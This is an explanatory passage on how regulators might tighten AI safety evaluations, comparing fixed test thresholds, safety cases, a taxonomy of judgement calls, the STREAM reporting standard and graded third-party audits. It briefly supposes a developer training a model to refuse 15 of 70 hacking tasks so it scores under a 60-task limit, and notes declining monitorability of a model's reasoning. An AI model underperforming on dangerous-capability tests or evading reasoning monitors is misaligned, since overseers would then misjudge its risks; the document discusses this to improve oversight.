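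Even the easiest breach to prove is hard to prove in practice, because the employer decides whether the duty applies. Frontier developers have less room to decide this for themselves, since computing power and revenue are easier to check than how much weight a recruiter gives to a score.

The city's own enforcement missed signs of possible non-compliance. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, an audit published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025, covered the same companies and identified at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance. The state's auditors were looking from outside too, so some employers may have had a good explanation, but the city could have asked them for it.

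The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Candidates seldom know that software rejected them, particularly if the employer never sent the required notice. The auditors also made test calls to the city's public helpline about hiring tools, and three-quarters never reached the right department. Officials acknowledged that they lacked the technical expertise to assess the tools, but they hadn't consulted the city's technology office, which could have helped.

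## Should evidence requirements be more specific, and who should write them?

New York City's hiring law specifies what to measure but lets each employer decide what result is good enough. Those are two of the seven decisions that turn a goal into a pass mark. Each proposal for narrowing the interpretive gap in AI would take some of these seven decisions away from the developer, or at least make the developer explain them. Supporters of these proposals disagree about which decisions matter most and who should make them.

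### Tests and limits from the regulator

A regulator could set one test and one limit for every company, as EU vehicle rules do for braking. Suppose the law required extra filters on any model that solves more than 60 of 100 official hacking tasks. Companies would know in advance what they had to do, officials could rerun the test, and buyers could compare scores. If the limit proved too lax, the public would know who had chosen it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends something close to this for OpenAI. It calls for "externally enforceable" thresholds and for the company to notify the authorities when a model crosses one.

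Such tests can go out of date quickly. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, point out that in less than a year ChatGPT got a new underlying model and gained the ability to read and create images. A safety standard for the original text-only product would not have covered most of that. In early 2023, outside programmers released AutoGPT, which ran several copies of a language model together to carry out multi-step plans. Nobody had tested the model for this because nobody had used it that way before.

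Companies can also prepare for a fixed test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. In a test for dangerous abilities, the developer gains from a low score. If a model can solve 70 of the 100 hacking tasks, the developer could train it to refuse 15 of them. The model would then score 55 and need no extra filters, but a criminal who reworded the requests might still get help with all 70.

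The regulator can make this harder by keeping the questions secret. In summer 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, as Bordoloi (2026) reports in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*. The programme starts with image analysis in fields such as quantum science, so it doesn't yet cover hacking or weapons.

Secrecy can go too far, however. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House hadn't disclosed the document, the measures or the starting date. The administration later declined to give key documents to a non-profit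 that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but if the measures and the pass mark are secret too, outsiders can't tell whether the test is any good or what passing it means. A regulator could publish the measures, the pass mark and some retired questions, and keep only the questions still in use secret.

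Governments may also need companies to build the tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a benchmark that Scale AI published with the US government's AI testing centre. It is meant to help US agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. Scale also sells training data to AI developers, so the regulator would have to check its tests for conflicts of interest.

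Even with a perfect test, the regulator would need a reason to set the threshold at 60 tasks rather than 40. If nobody knows which score is dangerous, the regulator would be writing a guess into law. One shared guess may still be better than a dozen private ones, because researchers could concentrate on checking it and the regulator could correct it for everyone at once.

### A dispute about safety cases

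With a safety case, the developer chooses the tests and argues that they are enough, and expert reviewers accept or reject the argument. One reason this suits AI is that two models with the same hacking score can pose different risks if one serves ten vetted laboratories and the other is open to the public. Reviewers can also ask about dangers that no official test covers. For this to work as it did offshore, the regulator would need the power to stop a release until it accepts the case. The AI Office doesn't have that power under the Code.

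Feakins and colleagues argued in March 2026 that much of the work on safety cases for frontier AI is based on a misreading of the tradition it borrows from. An influential 2024 paper by Clymer and colleagues justifies safety cases for AI partly on the grounds that six British industries use them. Feakins and colleagues reply that this is a good reason only if AI developers adopt those industries' methods as well as the name.

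Their main complaint is that most AI safety cases start only at release, so the case for a finished model's safety rests on testers having found nothing dangerous in it. In aerospace, by contrast, a safety case starts with the engineering decisions that made an accident less likely, and testing what happens when a bird hits a propeller is only one step. A comparable decision in AI would be to limit what a model learns about weapons, which is possible only during training.

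They also found that some AI safety cases omit the argument connecting evidence to claims. One template from researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute attaches evidence directly to the claim that a model poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without explaining why that evidence is enough. The laboratory trial with beginners shows why the explanation matters, since high scores on biology questions were a poor guide to what people could do in practice.

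The sharpest disagreement is over whether safety-case arguments should become hard standards. Clymer and colleagues suggested that regulators could make the arguments concrete and turn them into rules. For example, if reviewers had accepted that a model scoring below a certain threshold couldn't help with a serious attack, regulators could apply that threshold to every developer. Feakins and colleagues object that a safety case has to change as the system and its uses change, and that safety cases come from a style of regulation that deliberately chose flexibility over prescription. Once an argument becomes a template, other developers can fill it in without thinking about their own systems.

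This objection is strong against freezing a whole argument but weaker against fixing parts of it. Britain kept some minimum standards offshore after it introduced safety cases. Feakins and colleagues see promise in an AI version of integrity levels, the graded targets defined in functional safety standards, though they acknowledge long-standing reservations about such levels. They also regret that frontier AI lacks the regulations and industry standards from which engineers in other fields derive specific requirements. They therefore seem to accept using fixed standards within an argument, but not in place of one.

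The comparison with aerospace is also limited, because engineers can calculate how a thicker blade changes an engine's strength, while AI developers often can't predict how a change in training will affect what a model does. A record of careful decisions is therefore weaker evidence of safety in AI, and the safety argument has to rely more on the final tests. Feakins and colleagues' argument is stronger where the effect of an early decision is reasonably clear, as when a developer leaves dangerous material out of the training data.

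They would also apply ALARP, the British test of whether risk has been reduced as far as is reasonably practicable. If a catastrophe were infinitely bad, even a tiny chance of it would seem to rule out any release. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem because a company may stop adding safety measures once more would cost grossly more than they are worth. But preventing an infinite loss would be worth any price, so the company would still have to put a finite value on the catastrophe before it could stop.

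Much then depends on the reviewers, who can miss problems if they are careless. The Nimrod's independent adviser, for example, endorsed a safety case without checking it properly. There may also be too few reviewers. If four experts needed three months for each case, reviewing forty new models a year would take forty person-years, more than the entire AI Office unit of 36 people could supply.

### A public list of judgement calls

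Martino Lena thinks it is too optimistic to ask regulators for fixed safety standards when the technology moves so fast. In November 2026, Lena proposed that the AI Office instead publish a taxonomy of the points in a model's life at which somebody has to make a value judgement. The taxonomy could follow the stages of the Code of Practice, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. Each provider would have to place its decisions in the taxonomy and state the principles behind them. The Office wouldn't prescribe the answers, but it could compare them across companies and over time.

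OpenAI's decision to count refusals as successes in capability tests would be one entry, because it reflects a preference for overestimating an ability over missing it. OpenAI also reported that monitoring the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder and less reliable. It released the model anyway, relied on the model's alignment as the main safeguard, and said it would accept no further loss of monitorability. Better science could measure this deterioration, but someone would still have to decide how much is acceptable.

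Some entries would concern company policy rather than testing. Anthropic didn't give Britain's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, and a few days later Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Martino Lena accepts that both decisions may have been defensible, but argues that a regulator shouldn't have to rely on a company's good faith.

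The proposal would take few resources, and the Office could start at once, because all three examples come from public documents. It would also improve on New York's hiring law in one way, since the regulator rather than the company would decide where an explanation is required. It also suits choices that remain open because people disagree, which no official test could settle.

Its weakness is that a company could explain every decision and still accept a reckless level of risk. Lawyers could write the reasons after the engineers had made the decision, and the Office would gain a clearer record but no new ground for stopping a release. Comparing companies might also entrench bad habits. If five of six providers make the same choice, the sixth will feel pressure to join them, whether or not the majority is right. Employers once copied each other's complaint procedures in the same way.

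### Common reports and advice on testing

The taxonomy covers why a company made its choices, while STREAM, a reporting standard, covers what readers need to know about the tests themselves. McCaslin and colleagues developed STREAM in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, starting with benchmarks for chemical and biological risks.

The checklist covers basic details, such as the number of questions, the exact version of the model, the filters in place during testing and the number of runs. It also includes which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, what evidence would prove the company's conclusion wrong, and whether the company settled this before testing. Other items are how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed. These answers would help a reader of Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.1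 judge the two weaknesses the company added to its reasoning after the tests.

Small omissions can make a score hard to interpret. To test its o3 model, OpenAI converted a published multiple-choice test on laboratory protocols to open-ended questions. This made the test harder and more realistic, but a reader who doesn't know about such a change might compare the score with results from the easier version. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, STREAM recommends that the company show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

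*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three company reports from spring 2025 with the checklist, partly to learn which recommendations are hard to follow. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* offers a similar format for reporting the risks of models that companies use internally. One report in this format is meant to satisfy three sets of rules, including the EU's Code, so companies wouldn't have to describe the same safeguards three times.

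STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test. A company could therefore follow it perfectly while describing a bad test, though the company's critics would at least have the details they need to point out that the test is bad.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces draft US government guidance, published in January 2026, on how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the EU, built on this draft with advice for outside evaluators. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises them to define what they want to measure before they start and to avoid tests on which the leading models all score too high to tell apart. It also advises them to look for the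 instructions that bring out a model's full ability and to record every change they make.

The same guide warns that automatic marking can lead evaluators to favour whatever a machine can score easily, and recommends comparing a sample of the marks with human judgement. It does not cover tests of safeguards, trials with human participants or the interpretation of results, so an evaluator who followed it could produce a trustworthy score without knowing whether the score is too high.

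Two further NIST drafts take different approaches. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), open for comment until 22 February, seeks common practices for measuring how much a model adds to what people can do. (SI is short for "super intelligence".) *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) instead gives organisations a four-stage method for building an assessment around their own goals. This would help a hospital that wants to test a triage model on its own patients, but two hospitals could follow the method faithfully and still get results that can't be compared.

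### Audits with a stated level of confidence

Readers of a company's report still have to trust that the company told the truth. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors with access to confidential information check developers' claims about safety and security. The auditors would also compare each company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

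Some argue that auditors should examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can be misleading. The public version of a model may be well protected while staff use a riskier version. A company may also loosen a filter a week after the audit. Auditors should therefore state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding should lapse when those conditions change.

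Since audits vary in depth, each would carry one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Typical length | What the auditors can do | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Test several versions of a model with the filters on or off, and see some internal information | Achievable |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more | Rerun some of the company's tests, read its safety documents and records of decisions, and interview staff | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
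| AAL-3, high | Several years | Inspect every model in full and look into any area of concern | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Detect deliberate deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The level describes how confident the auditors are in their conclusion, so an AAL-3 audit could find with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

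An audit at AAL-2 could have helped in the dispute over OpenAI's coding model. The Midas Project could see only the published documents, but auditors could have read the internal assessments of the model's autonomy and asked staff how they had understood the framework before the release.

However, an auditor also needs clear criteria to audit against. If a company has promised only "robust safeguards", an auditor can confirm that it kept its promise, but this means little because the promise is so vague. Brundage and colleagues partly address this by letting auditors define their own measures and criteria. A private firm would then set the criteria, probably while being paid by the company it audits. Some of the paper's authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which already evaluate AI companies. They know the work well, but their organisations could benefit from more demand for it.

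To keep auditors honest, the paper recommends disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and research into other ways of paying for audits. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron. The government would approve this body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

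Manheim and colleagues had already proposed a standing board to write and update the methods that auditors use. They argue that publishing another fixed standard can do harm, because developers and auditors already face many inconsistent standards that soon go out of date. Their board would have auditors examine how a company develops its models and whether its staff take safety seriously, and it would consult people AI systems might harm.

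Unlike a published checklist, a standing board would make somebody responsible for keeping the methods current. It would need to work much faster than the European standards committee, which took five years to produce its first harmonised standard for the AI Act. But if the board changed the methods every few months, companies would have less notice of what it expected, and nobody could compare one year's results with the next. The board would also need experts who understand frontier models, and many of them work for the companies it would oversee.

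### What each proposal would settle

| Proposal | What it would settle | What it would leave open | Staff and access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests and limits | The measure, conditions, threshold and consequence, for every company | Dangers that the test doesn't cover | Specialists who keep renewing the test; access to run each model |
| Safety cases with expert review | All seven decisions for one system, once reviewers accept the case | Whether other reviewers would have agreed | Many senior experts; internal documents from the design stage onwards |
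| Taxonomy of judgement calls | Where the provider must explain itself | What the provider decides | A few analysts; written explanations |
| Common reporting format | What readers learn about each test | Whether the test and the limit are good | Staff time at the company; an outside body for sensitive details |
| Graded audits | Whether the company's claims are true | How much risk is acceptable, unless the auditor decides | Teams of auditors for weeks or years; limited to full internal access |
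| Audit standards board | How auditors should work | How much risk is acceptable, unless the law lets the board decide | A permanent expert body; experience from audits |

Only the first two would take the decision about acceptable risk away from the developer. The other four would make that decision easier to see, check or criticise. They are also much easier to introduce, because most of them don't require people to agree on a number.

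The proposals can work together. Common reports would show what each company measured, and auditors could confirm that the reports were accurate. After a few years, the regulator would have comparable results from several companies and a better basis for setting a limit. Until it set one, each company would continue to set its own.

### Where the supporters part

Hardly anyone in this debate opposes more disclosure, but people disagree about whether it should come before limits on what developers may do or alongside them. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) separate rules about how developers work from rules about what they may do, much as food law separates nutrition labels from bans on ingredients. They argue that a lack of evidence is a reason to introduce rules about how developers work now, because those rules produce the evidence lawmakers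 say they are waiting for. They also warn that the tobacco industry used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. But a company that fully discloses a dangerous model can still release it. Anyone who expects serious harm within a year or two will therefore want at least a provisional limit straight away, while someone who expects more time can collect data first.

A second disagreement is whether a doubtful numerical limit is better than none. Supporters of fixed limits can argue that a mistake in one published limit is easier to find and correct than mistakes in a dozen private ones. Feakins and colleagues and Martino Lena worry more about rules that stay in force after the technology has changed. Much of this disagreement depends on how quickly the regulator can revise a limit. American officials repeatedly raised the limit on supercomputer exports and still fell behind the market.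 A bad first choice would be less of a risk if the regulator could replace a test within weeks.

More speed or data would not settle who may accept a risk on other people's behalf. Feakins and colleagues say that regulators, users and developers all need to decide how much remaining risk they will tolerate, but in the tradition they describe, the owner of the risk decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. Martino Lena would leave the decision with the provider but open it to challenge. Brundage and colleagues would give more of it to private auditors who work to government-approved standards. A taxonomy and an honest audit can satisfy people who think a company may make these decisions as long as it explains them, but people who think only a public authority may make them will want a legal limit, even a rough one.
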